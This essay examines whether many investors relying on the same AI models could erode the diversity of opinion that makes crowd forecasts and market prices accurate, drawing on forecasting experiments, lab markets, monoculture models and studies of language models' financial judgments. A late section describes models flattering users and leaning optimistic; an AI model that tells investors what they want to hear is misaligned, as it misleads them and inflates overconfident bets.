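| Error of the average | 0 | 3.75 |

Looking at the others' forecasts halves the typical person's error, but the first person's mistake affects everyone's forecast, so the errors no longer cancel out.

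Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where professionals, students and amateurs forecast companies' earnings. The site recorded whether users had looked at the page with everyone else's forecasts before making their own. Da and Huang studied 2,147 earnings announcements from 2012 to 2015. People who had looked were individually more accurate by about 0.7 cents a share. But 59 percent of the time, the average forecast of those who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average of those who had.

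They traced this to the two parts of Page's diversity theorem. People who had looked usually made smaller individual errors, but their forecasts also varied less, and the loss of variety outweighed the gain in accuracy.

People may look at others' forecasts because they know little themselves, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one made within a day of it by someone who could see other users' forecasts. Everyone could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts.

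The blind forecasts were slightly worse individually, by about a quarter of a cent. But their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 announcements. That is decent evidence but not overwhelming, since a coin tossed 103 times would come up heads at least 62 times in about one attempt in forty. (Da and Huang report a much smaller probability than this simple count gives.)

In a pilot with 13 companies, the blind forecasters could revise their forecasts as soon as they saw the others'. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Some differences were tiny. For Apple, the original average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45.

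The experiment convinced Estimize, which since November 2015 has hidden other people's forecasts until users have made their own. For the same companies, its average forecast beat that of Wall Street analysts 57 percent of the time before the change and 64 percent of the time in the following year. Other things may have changed too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The damage also depended on whose forecasts people saw. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others looked at their forecasts. The most-watched users weren't more accurate than others, but the average forecast tended to move toward theirs. Overconfidence reduced the damage, because people who gave their own information too much weight made forecasts that still reflected it.

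Of these studies, the one on Estimize comes closest to addressing what happens when many investors consult the same source. However, it measures forecasts rather than prices, and Estimize users compete for points and prizes rather than trading profits.

### Markets don't always pool what traders know

The best-known laboratory evidence that a market can combine what different traders know comes from a 1988 study by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder. In one of their markets, a share was worth 50, 240 or 490, and each trader learned one value that the share did not have. If the share was worth 50, half the traders knew it wasn't 240 and half knew it wasn't 490. Their combined information was enough to identify the value, and Plott and Sunder found that prices moved toward it.

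In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students and four times as much data. They registered their plan in advance, and they couldn't reproduce the result. Prices were closer to what you would expect if traders used only their own hints and learned nothing from other people's trades.

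In the example, a trader who knows the share isn't worth 240 values it at 270, halfway between 50 and 490. A trader who knows it isn't worth 490 values it at 145, halfway between 50 and 240. If neither group learns from the other, the first group buys the shares and the price is 270, more than five times the true value of 50. The optimists set the price, as in Miller's theory, even though every trader has understood their own hint correctly.

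Corgnet and colleagues did find a design that worked. Instead of one share, traders bought and sold three contracts, each paying out only if the share's value turned out to be a particular number. The payouts were the same for everyone. Prices were then closer to the pooled answer in all eight sessions. Real prediction markets work much like this, which may be why Kalshi's prices are so accurate. An ordinary share combines every possible future into one price, so the result gives some support to John Kay's doubts about letting crowds value companies. Corgnet and colleagues want someone else to replicate the design before anyone relies on it.

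Results also depended on who was trading in an experiment by Cipriani and colleagues, which gave traders hints each period about the next dividend. When a high dividend was followed by a low one, the price should have dropped by 200, but it dropped by 127 among the London professionals and 46 among the students. When the order was reversed, the price should have stayed level, but it rose by 4 among the professionals and fell by 51 among the students. The students' price fell by similar amounts in both cases, so it hardly reflected the hints.

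### From six traders to ten thousand

Experiments can establish causes that the history of crashes can't, because researchers assign people to conditions at random. But laboratory markets have few traders, which makes a weak shared error hard to detect. The averaging formula shows why, again assuming each trader is typically off by 20 dollars.

| Error correlation | Typical error of the average, 6 traders | Typical error of the average, 10,000 traders |
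|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.16 | $0.20 |
| 0.1 | $10.00 | $6.33 |

With six traders, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes the average only about a fifth less accurate, and researchers could easily miss an effect that small in 30 markets. Levine and colleagues suspect, for other reasons, that their results understate the problem in real markets.

Other differences could make laboratory bubbles larger than real ones. Laboratory shares lose value on a fixed schedule until they are worthless, which real shares rarely do, so inexperienced traders may be slow to get used to it. The students could also trade only with one another, while in a real market professionals like those in London can trade against amateurs. But Porter and Smith's remedy, shared experience, may be rare in a real boom, which draws in people who have never lived through a crash.

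Some companies on Estimize attract more forecasters than others, which allows a rough check on whether shared errors are worse in larger groups. After the site began hiding forecasts, its success rate against Wall Street rose by 9 percentage points for companies with up to ten forecasts, but by only 4 points for those with more than thirty. The formula predicts the opposite, although the second group was small and its improvement wasn't statistically significant.

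## How could a common AI interpreter of news change the diversity of opinion?

Investors disagree about a share either because they know different things or because they interpret the same information differently. Someone who has heard from a supplier that orders are down will value a company lower than someone who hasn't. Two people who have read the same earnings report can also disagree, because one notices the growing sales and the other the shrinking margins. If both ask the same AI model what the report means, this second kind of disagreement may disappear.

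### Different facts and different readings

Most models of trading used to assume that everyone reads public news the same way. Under that assumption, people can still trade after an announcement, because those who were less sure of their opinions change them more. But there should be little trading when the price hardly moves, since the news can't have changed many minds.

Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, argued against the assumption that investors interpret public news the same way. It didn't fit the trading and returns around announcements, or analysts' revisions of their earnings forecasts. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later found evidence that when people trade on news that barely moves the price, they are interpreting it differently from one another.

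Cookson and Niessner (2020), in *Why Don't We Agree?*, estimated how much investors disagree because they have different information and how much because they interpret information differently. They used StockTwits, a social network where people post optimistic or pessimistic messages about shares and say in their profiles how they invest, such as by studying price charts or company accounts. They treated disagreement among people with the same approach as a sign of different information, and disagreement between approaches as a sign of different interpretations. Each accounted for about half of the total.

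The split is rough because two people who both study accounts can read the same accounts differently, and a chart reader may never open an earnings report. Cookson and Niessner partly address the second problem in their 2016 draft by reporting that all the groups posted in a similar pattern after earnings announcements, and that those who study accounts didn't post earlier than the rest. The users were enthusiasts who posted in 2013 and 2014, and fund managers may differ from them.

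Taken at face value, the split means that an AI model that made everyone's readings identical but did not change their information would remove about half of the disagreement. Trading would fall by less. *Why Don't We Agree?* (Bhasin, 2020), a summary of the study for the CFA Institute, reports that disagreement within groups leads to 2.5 to 4 times as much trading as disagreement between them. Different readings would then account for only 20 to 29 percent of the trading that comes from disagreement, so trading volume would be a poor measure of how much diversity had been lost.

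### When a new reading helps the average, and when it takes over

Suppose again that a share is worth 100 dollars and that each of many investors is typically off by 20 dollars, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. Their average estimate is typically off by about 6.3 dollars. Some investors then replace their own estimates with one from an AI model that gives everyone the same answer. The model is typically off by only 10 dollars, and its error is independent of the error that investors share.

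If x is the fraction who do, then

variance of the average error = (1 − x)² × 40 + x² × 100

The 40 is the variance of the error that people share (0.1 × 20²), and the 100 is the variance of the model's error.

| Share of investors following the AI | Typical error of one investor | Spread of opinions | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.0 | $19.0 | $6.3 |
| 29% | $17.7 | $16.9 | $5.3 |
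| 50% | $15.8 | $14.7 | $5.9 |
| 57% | $15.1 | $13.7 | $6.3 |
| 100% | $10.0 | $0 | $10.0 |

The first investors to follow the AI make the average estimate more accurate, because the AI's error partly cancels the error that everyone else shares. The average is most accurate when 29 percent of investors follow the AI. Above 57 percent, it is less accurate than it was before the AI existed. When everyone follows the AI, the average equals the AI's estimate, so nothing offsets the AI's error.

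Disagreement shrinks from the first user, even while the average estimate is improving, and so does the premium that optimists add to a price when short selling is difficult. A model that is typically off by between 6.3 and 20 dollars would improve each user's estimate but make the average estimate worse if everyone relied on it.

The example assumes that the AI's error is independent of the error people share, which is probably too generous. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including their mistaken theories about companies, so a model may well be too optimistic about the same shares as people are. The next table varies the correlation between the model's error and people's shared error.

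| Correlation with people's shared error | Best share of AI users | Typical error of the average at that share | Typical error if half use the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | $5.35 | $5.92 |
| 0.25 | 22% | $5.88 | $6.55 |
| 0.5 | 11% | $6.25 | $7.13 |
| 0.75 | 0% | $6.32 | $7.66 |

At a correlation of 0.5 there is almost nothing to gain, and above about 0.63 even the first few users make the average worse.

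Investors may also neither ignore the AI nor copy its estimate exactly. Suppose everyone combines the AI's estimate with their own, and the errors are again independent. Each person's estimate is most accurate with 80 percent of the weight on the AI. It is then typically off by 8.9 dollars, less than either estimate alone. But the average of their estimates is off by 8.1 dollars, compared with 6.3 dollars without the AI. A weight of 29 percent would reduce the average's error to 5.3 dollars, but each person would be off by 14.6 dollars, so nobody who wants to be right would choose it. Morris and Shin's public signal creates the same conflict.

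### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studied a similar conflict in hiring. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crops if every field grows the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even without a rare shock of this kind, which is the usual worry.

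In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firm that goes second hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. One of three candidates is outstanding and worth 100 to whichever firm hires them, and the other two are worth nothing. A firm using its own judgment ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 52 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 18 percent. The table shows a firm's expected gain.

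| | The other firm uses its own judgment | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own judgment | 41.25 | 40.6 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 42.75 | 41.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get 41.0 each, though they would have got 41.25 each by using their own judgment. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second firm judging separately may notice a candidate the first one missed.

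The loss in this case is tiny, and Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that there is a limit to how large such a loss can be. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses its own advice selfishly. The proof requires every source to be more likely right than wrong about which of two candidates is better. If sources can be systematically wrong, the limit rises, and if there is no restriction on how wrong they can be, there is no limit.

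That condition matters for markets because in a bubble many people are wrong in the same direction. The comparison with hiring is also loose because a firm that hires someone takes that person out of the pool, whereas any number of investors can buy the same company's shares and push up the price.

### Agreement without copying

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes a warning from Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could promote herding because people would be "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". This isn't herding in the strict sense, because AI users don't watch one another. Each believes the answer on their own screen and may think of it as private research.

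This affects how the price behaves. Avery and Zemsky showed that a moving price discourages people from copying. In the earlier example of their market, three purchases in a row raise a share's price from 50 to 89 dollars, because the dealer treats them as three separate hints, each right two times in three.

Now suppose all three buyers asked the same AI model, whose answer is also right two times in three. They have only one hint among them, so the share is worth 67 dollars, not 89. A fourth user who gets the same answer and treats it as their own research values the share at 94 dollars and buys as well. The rising price doesn't discourage these buyers, because none of them knows that it is rising because of the answer they already have.

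If the dealer knew how many buyers used the model, the price would stop at 67 dollars and there would be no overpricing. So the damage depends on how well the rest of the market can recognize AI-driven orders, just as the damage in October 1987 depended on whether buyers knew that the sellers were following a rule.

### Hidden similarity and synchronized selling

Several theoretical papers from 2026 model markets that include AI traders. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, start from the idea that AI traders can look different in calm times and still be alike underneath.

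In Qiu and Han's model, each trader processes market data in two steps. The trader first turns the data into a set of features, called a representation, and then weights those features to forecast the next price change. Firms that build on the same AI model end up with similar features, though each can still choose its own weights.

For example, suppose two traders base their forecasts only on the recent price trend and the latest earnings news. One gives the trend double weight and the other gives earnings double weight. In a calm week the trend scores +1 and earnings −1, so their forecasts are +1 and −1, and they trade with each other. In a panic both features score −5, so both forecasts are −15 and both traders sell. A trader who used a different feature, such as how cheap shares are relative to their dividends, might have bought. Measuring how much the first two disagreed in the calm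 week would not reveal that they would both sell in a panic.

Qiu and Han add a rule for how much each trader holds:

holding = (forecast + friction × previous holding) / (caution × estimated variance + friction)

Friction is the cost of changing a position, so holdings adjust gradually. With a forecast of 1, a friction of 1, and caution times variance equal to 0.5, a trader settles at a holding of 2. If calm prices halve the estimated variance, the holding gradually rises toward 4. If a shock then raises caution times variance to 2, the trader cuts the holding from 4 to about 1.7 in one step, even though its forecast hasn't changed. If most traders built up their positions together, they also sell together, to a single dealer who moves the price more per order as unwanted shares accumulate.

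Falling estimates of risk play a similar role in LeBaron's simulations. Qiu and Han add the claim that shared features make crashes more likely even among traders with different attitudes to risk and different speeds of learning. They expect the danger to rise sharply once features become similar enough, well before the features are identical. The paper describes a good test of these hypotheses but gives no results from it. In the test, two groups of traders disagree equally in calm times, but only one group shares features, and both then face the same shocks. Every trader in the model also uses the same estimate of variance, so some of the synchronized selling would happen even if their features differed.

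### Crowded signals that lose their profit

Funds that trade on the same AI signals also compete away the profit. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model a market with repeating patterns that help predict prices. An AI investor sees each pattern with two kinds of error, one that all AI systems share and one of its own. Human investors make independent errors, which may be larger. When AI investors spot a pattern and trade on it, they push the price toward where the pattern says it should be, and the opportunity fades. The time it takes to lose half its profit is

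half-life = 0.69 / (natural rate of decay + extra decay from AI trading)

Meng and Chen set the natural decay rate at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. They put the current half-life at about 18 months, with 70 percent of institutions using AI. They calculated the extra decay from that 18-month figure, so the model doesn't independently predict the shorter half-life. Their evidence that funds' portfolios and returns are converging also comes mostly from simulations they tuned to resemble real data.

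Meng and Chen's formula for the extra decay also has a problem. It makes the extra decay proportional to the correlation between AI systems' errors, so AI traders with independent errors would cause none. But the model's AI traders all detect the real pattern whether or not their errors are alike, and their combined orders would remove the profit either way. Vanishing profits would therefore be weak evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes, because profits could equally vanish when many traders are right at once.

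AI systems also learn from prices that their own trading has changed. With Meng and Chen's figures, a pattern looks only about a third as strong in the data as it would if AI systems hadn't traded on it. Funds keep paying for AI anyway, partly because managers who fail along with everyone else keep their jobs. If everyone used similar AI, the funds as a group would earn nothing extra.

Meng and Chen's result about prices resembles the adoption example. Some AI use makes prices more accurate on average, but the level of use that is best for average accuracy is higher than the level that best limits extreme errors. This is because a fall in price can make AI systems sell, which lowers the price again. If each round of selling is 23 percent as large as the one before, the total fall is 1.3 times the original shock, about what they get with their example values.

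### The same method of learning

In *Equilibrium Information Aggregation Under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026), the traders' AI systems use the same method but have no errors in common. Each trader has a private hint about a share's value and can see its price. A perfectly rational trader would take account of how the hint, the value and the price are all related. These traders instead use a simple learning algorithm called a Chow-Liu tree, which keeps only the two strongest of the three links between these quantities.

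If the price reflected nearly everything traders knew, each trader's hint would be more closely linked to the price than to the share's value. The algorithm would then connect the hint to the price and drop its link to value, and traders would act on the price alone. But a price can't reflect hints that nobody trades on, so the market has to settle where the price is only moderately informative and some traders still find their own hints worth using.

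Ellis and colleagues illustrate this with five types of trader, private hints whose noise is as large as the uncertainty about the share's value, and very little random trading. Their formulas imply that the price would capture about 83 percent of the variation in the share's value if traders were rational, but only 69 percent with the algorithm. Only about one trader in 250 uses a private hint. The gap remains as random trading disappears, but it shrinks as more types of trader with new hints join.

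Traders who start out identical can come to use different models in this market, so a shared method doesn't have to produce shared opinions. The price is less accurate because nearly everyone relies on the same public number. A Chow-Liu tree is much simpler than a language model, and Ellis and colleagues chose it partly because they could solve the mathematics exactly. It is an open question whether more sophisticated systems would lose as much information.

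### The case for a common interpreter

AI can make markets more accurate if it reads news well enough. It can read a long filing in seconds and explain it competently to people who could never afford an analyst, many of whom would otherwise have relied on a friend's tip or the latest headline.

How much diversity a common AI could remove also depends on how similar investors' opinions already are. If the correlation between their errors were 0.4 instead of 0.1, as it might be in the middle of a craze, their average would be off by 12.6 dollars. If they all switched to the AI in the example, the error would drop to 10 dollars. Switching increases the error only when the correlation is below 0.25. Someone who thinks small investors mostly chase the same stories therefore has fairly little reason to worry about them all asking the same sensible model.

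A single system can also contain a lot of variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one algorithm combining many different ones could match or beat them used separately, although somebody would still have to pay to collect the varied data.

The same paper argues that competition limits the harm. If everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding information the algorithm missed, so the monoculture can last only if the algorithm is accurate enough to leave rivals little to gain. This incentive appears in the adoption example. Before the AI arrives, the price averages out individual mistakes, and an investor's own estimate adds nothing to it. Once everyone follows the AI, an ordinary estimate becomes useful. An investor who values the share 20 dollars below the price, and who weighs the two estimates by their accuracy, should expect the price to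 be 4 dollars too high and can sell.

That short sale isn't a great bet. The price would turn out to be too low about one time in three, and in those cases the investor would lose money even if it went straight to fundamental value. In a real market, the mispricing may grow first, and borrowing the shares costs money. Specialists with better independent information would do better, and they are the people most likely to correct a shared mistake.

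Meng and Chen doubt that the incentive to differ is strong enough. They argue that funds have access to much the same data, that managers feel safer using a proven method than an unusual one, and that AI lets rivals copy a new discovery within days. The first two are good reasons to expect funds to stay similar. The third is weaker, because traders who copy a discovery that a share is overpriced will bring its price down sooner.

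AI systems that trade on their own may respond less than people do to incentives to choose differently from others. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* distinguishes the similarity AI systems start with from the similarity they adopt because they are rewarded for it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment with games in which players could earn more by choosing differently from one another. People's choices became more varied, but language models' choices stayed as similar as before. In that paper's own simulation, AI systems choosing freight carriers agree to an extreme degree on the first day. Whether they keep agreeing depends on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings change in response to their choices.

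## Do AI models read the same news in the same way?

AI can make investors' opinions more alike only if it gives them similar answers. Different companies' models often give different answers about what a single headline means for a share price. Their answers are more alike on which shares to buy, and they often make the same mistake on questions with a known answer.

### Six models, one headline

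Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, gave six models 133,867 headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024. Five of the models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, and the sixth was Microsoft's version of OpenAI's technology. Each model labeled every headline good, bad or unknown for the share price over the next day, week and month, and scored it for each period from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive).

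| Period | Average spread of the six scores (standard deviation) | Spread as a share of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 8.4 | 13% |
| Next week | 14.6 | 31% |
| Next month | 8.3 | 15% |

Three models that scored a headline 50, 50 and 65 would have a spread of 8.7. The labels showed a similar pattern. Labels for the next day differed less on average than if five models had chosen "good" and one "unknown", while labels for the next week differed more than if three had chosen "good" and three "unknown".

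One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and would license its brand there. Four models labelled this good for AMC over the next day because it brought in cash or made the company more flexible. OpenAI's and Google's models labelled it bad because AMC would lose revenue. For the next month, the OpenAI and Google labels changed to good, Mistral's changed to bad, and the other three changed to unknown. Microsoft's version of an OpenAI model and OpenAI's own model gave different labels for the next day, so even models from one developer can differ.

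To find out why the models disagreed, Cheng and colleagues extracted the cause and effect named in each model's short explanation of its label for the most disputed headlines. Models that chose the same label named more similar causes than models that chose different ones (0.39 against 0.30, where 1 means identical). The labels also followed consistent patterns: when the cause was technological, Google's and Mistral's models were more likely to label the news good, and Anthropic's tended to label it bad. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models reason differently and that their disagreement isn't just noise. The patterns in the labels are better evidence for this than the explanations, because each model wrote its explanation after its label, so the explanation may only be a justification of the label.

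The models' common reading was partly right, since a share returned about 0.13 percentage points more the next day when their average score was one standard deviation higher. An extra standard deviation of disagreement among the models went with returns 0.12 points lower over the rest of the week and 0.33 points lower over the rest of the month, and with about 5 percent more trading the next day. Miller's theory predicts low returns after disagreement, and this pattern was stronger for small companies and those whose analysts disagreed.

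An ambiguous headline would divide people as well as models, so all of this could happen even if no investor used AI. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at times when ChatGPT was down. The link between the models' disagreement and returns over the rest of the week was 67 percent weaker during these outages, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

Two smaller comparisons also found partial agreement. *Beyond Polarity* (2026) compared four systems for scoring oil news and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.68, with the highest between the two language models that used the same prompt. *Beyond Sentiment* (2026) reports that FinBERT, an older system built to classify financial text, and a LLaMA model disagreed about whether news was positive in 53.5 percent of articles. Neutral counted as not positive, so many of these disagreements may be mild.

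### When the question is open

Cheng and colleagues chose the company and the news and asked the models only to judge them, but an investor who asks what to buy leaves the choice of company to the model. Every day since August 2025, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, have been asking two versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for stock portfolios in the way an ordinary saver might.

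The portfolios held an average of 40.9 percent in semiconductor companies, according to *AI managed household portfolios*, Altiorem's summary of the study. The companies in them had received an average of 156,800 news articles, compared with 16,500 for the average listed company. One version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 stocks and put 18 to 20 percent of the money in Nvidia, while Gemini typically held only four or five stocks. The models also favored large companies whose shares had recently risen. The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by about 1.7 percentage points over six months, but their lead over similar stocks was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

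Cheng's and Carlin's results are compatible, because two models can disagree about what an announcement means for AMC even if neither would mention AMC when asked for a good stock. So investors who ask AI to interpret news about shares they already follow may keep more of their differences of opinion than those who ask it for stock ideas. Buying heavily covered companies that have already risen resembles the trend following that inflates bubbles in LeBaron's simulations. Large companies are usually easy to sell short, so any overpricing of their shares probably comes from errors that investors share.

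Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers to open-ended questions are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 percent of the answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4 percent. The weaver came fourth, in 13.6 percent.

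Schaeffer and colleagues also question how the original paper measured likeness. It counted two answers as alike if they scored above 0.8 on a similarity measure, but 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also score above 0.8. Answers to the same question in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some real likeness remains. People might also think of a river first, but nobody collected human answers for comparison.

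AI models seem to behave differently from one another in trading contests. Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, gives models equal sums and identical instructions and lets them trade on their own. Six models started the first season, in fall 2025, with $10,000 each. After about two weeks, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and GPT-5 had $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. In a later round, eight models traded American technology stocks in four contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that they made "wildly different decisions" and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable.

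The contests are weak evidence about how models read news. In the first season, the models traded cryptocurrency using market data but no news, and Nof1 warned that the results might be luck, according to Stocktwits' *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*. Final balances also exaggerate differences of opinion when traders borrow. If two models each bet ten times their capital on opposite sides of a 5 percent move, one gains 50 percent and the other loses 50 percent.

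### Agreement isn't the same as shared error

If six models all rate a fire at a company's main factory as bad for its shares, they are probably right. Researchers can tell correct agreement from shared error only if they know the right answer. The spread of scores in Cheng's study and the portfolios in Carlin's measure agreement, while other studies measure shared error.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and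 had different designs. If this holds for financial questions, better models would make fewer errors, but the errors they still made would be more alike.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because test writers include tempting wrong answers that may fool humans too. Kim and colleagues also found correlated errors, measured against human ratings, in ratings of how well résumés fit job descriptions, but none of their tests was about finance.

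Average correlation can also understate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found average error correlations of 0.46 on one set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. A standard statistical formula based on those averages predicts that all 15 would be wrong on 0.1 percent of the first set and 0.5 percent of the second. They were actually all wrong on 3.3 percent (16 of 480) and 3.0 percent (6 of 200). The paper compares this with the formulas banks used for mortgage securities, which had the same weakness. The counts are small, and some of those questions may have been faulty.

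Forecasting is closer to what investors do. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research.

Much of that 0.77 may reflect chance in the outcomes rather than mistakes. Suppose three forecasters consider many events that each have a 30 percent chance of happening, and each forecaster typically misjudges that chance by 10 percentage points, independently of the others. When an event happens, all three forecasts are about 70 points too low, and when it doesn't, all three are about 30 points too high. If their errors were measured against outcomes, as Spiro did, the correlation would be about 0.95.

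Spiro's stronger evidence is that all three models' probabilities were too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The models' errors also varied across topics in a similar way to those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. That comparison covers only five topics, but it suggests the models learned some of their mistakes from people. If so, an AI model's error would do less to offset the error investors already share than in the optimistic version of the adoption example.

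*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) has the most recent evidence on stocks. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. In 189 cases, all three models gave a buy or sell call on the same stock on the same day. More than 95 percent of these were unanimous buys, both in calm markets and after falls. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so a majority vote, which was right 59.9 percent of the time, did about as well as a single model.

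These numbers exaggerate the likeness. Models that make the same call on the same stock must be right or wrong together, so the correlation mostly reflects their agreement. Zhang also left out hold recommendations. Sell recommendations made up 27.5 percent of DeepSeek's calls and 1.8 percent of Claude's, but DeepSeek's sell calls rarely came when both other models recommended buying or selling. The optimism is not peculiar to AI either, since 830 of Zhang's own 833 calls were buys.

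### Different answers from one model

Two people who ask the same model the same question can get different answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random. This makes opinions look more varied without making them independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking models for rough estimates of quantities. One model's repeated answers scattered around their average with almost no correlation between them, but that average was often wrong. The average errors of different models had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that aren't distorted by extreme cases.

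Suppose each model is typically off by 20 dollars in valuing a share, and thousands of people ask the same one. The answers they get vary, but the average is still off by about 20 dollars, because averaging cancels only the random variation between answers. Averaging the answers of three models would reduce the error to 11.5 dollars if the models' errors were independent, but only to 17.5 dollars at a correlation of 0.65.

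An AI's advice can also depend on what people write in their prompts. Carlin and colleagues found in advance that changing the language or tone of a request made no difference to the portfolios, according to Altiorem. But real users also reveal different things about themselves. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2's recommendations varied with a person's gender, financial knowledge and experience with AI. Men and women received different advice on how much to hold in shares. Two thirds of the gap arose because they wrote different prompts, and the other third appeared even when the prompts were identical apart from a gender label.

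When AI advice depends on the user, some disagreement remains among investors, but users in the same group may share the same errors. Newer models may also tailor their advice less. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that portfolios from the GPT-5.4 family were more alike across clients than those from the older GPT-4o. Web search made portfolios better diversified, but it also moved the GPT-5.4 family's advice toward the same current products.

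### Flattery and optimism

Many models tend to agree with the user. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested this in financial tasks and found only small to modest drops in accuracy when users disputed a correct answer. It also tested models when personal information about the user pointed toward the wrong answer. An assistant that remembers a user's past enthusiasm for a company might be swayed this way.

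When an AI model flatters its users, it works against the uniformity of opinion that a shared model is supposed to cause. If a model tells each of the four investors from the earlier example, who value a share at 70, 90, 110 and 150 dollars, that their reasoning is sound, their estimates stay as far apart as before and the average stays at 105. But each investor becomes more certain, and so may make a larger bet and take longer to change their mind. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, this kind of overconfidence makes bubbles larger. Investors would still disagree, and their disagreement would still add a premium to prices, but they would learn less from one another.

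A leaning toward optimism has a different effect, because it moves everyone the same way. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) compared human and AI-generated replies to posts about stocks on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for amateur traders. A language model estimated how likely the stock was to rise, judging first from the post alone and then from the post with a reply. AI replies raised that estimate by 3 percentage points on average, while human replies lowered it by 23.

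The AI replies were also more optimistic than the human ones under pessimistic posts, so simple agreement with the post can't explain the gap. Telling the model to answer as a professional investor closed only 14 percent of it. A version of the model without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant was less optimistic, which suggests this training adds to the optimism. But most of the gap comes from skeptical human replies, and people on another forum might be less skeptical. The model, Mistral-7B, was also a small one released in 2023.

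### Built-in leanings and borrowed opinions

Models can share an opinion before they read any news. Li and Yu (2025), in *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, asked ten models survey questions that other researchers had put to investors about companies' environmental and social records. On a scale from 0 to 4, the models rated the financial importance of these issues at 2.84 on average, compared with 2.29 among fund managers. Their forecasts of long-run returns varied by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 4 to 5 points among ordinary American investors. Nobody yet knows which forecasts are right, so the shared opinion may not be an error. It would still push the models' answers about news of, say, a factory's emissions in the same direction for everyone who asked.

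Models also pick up opinions from the documents they read. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 18 models 8,868 analysts' reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. GPT-5 matched the analyst's rating 87.4 percent of the time when the sentence stating it was removed, and 94.6 percent when that sentence was included. When Hu and Zhao replaced the rating with a false one, GPT-5 adopted the false rating in about a third of cases, although it can't have chosen that rating more than about 13 percent of the time when no rating was stated. Across models, the share of false ratings adopted ranged from 11 to 60 percent.

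This matters because analysts tend to make the same mistake of rating stocks too highly. In Hu and Zhao's data, 72 percent of the ratings were bullish and only 0.3 percent bearish, although by their measure about 30 percent of the stocks went on to do badly. When they could see the ratings, nearly all models were right about a third of the time, which was no better than chance and about the same as the analysts. Removing every strongly opinionated sentence made most models slightly more accurate. So two AI models from different companies could repeat the same analyst's mistake if both had read that analyst's report.

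### How current the tested models are

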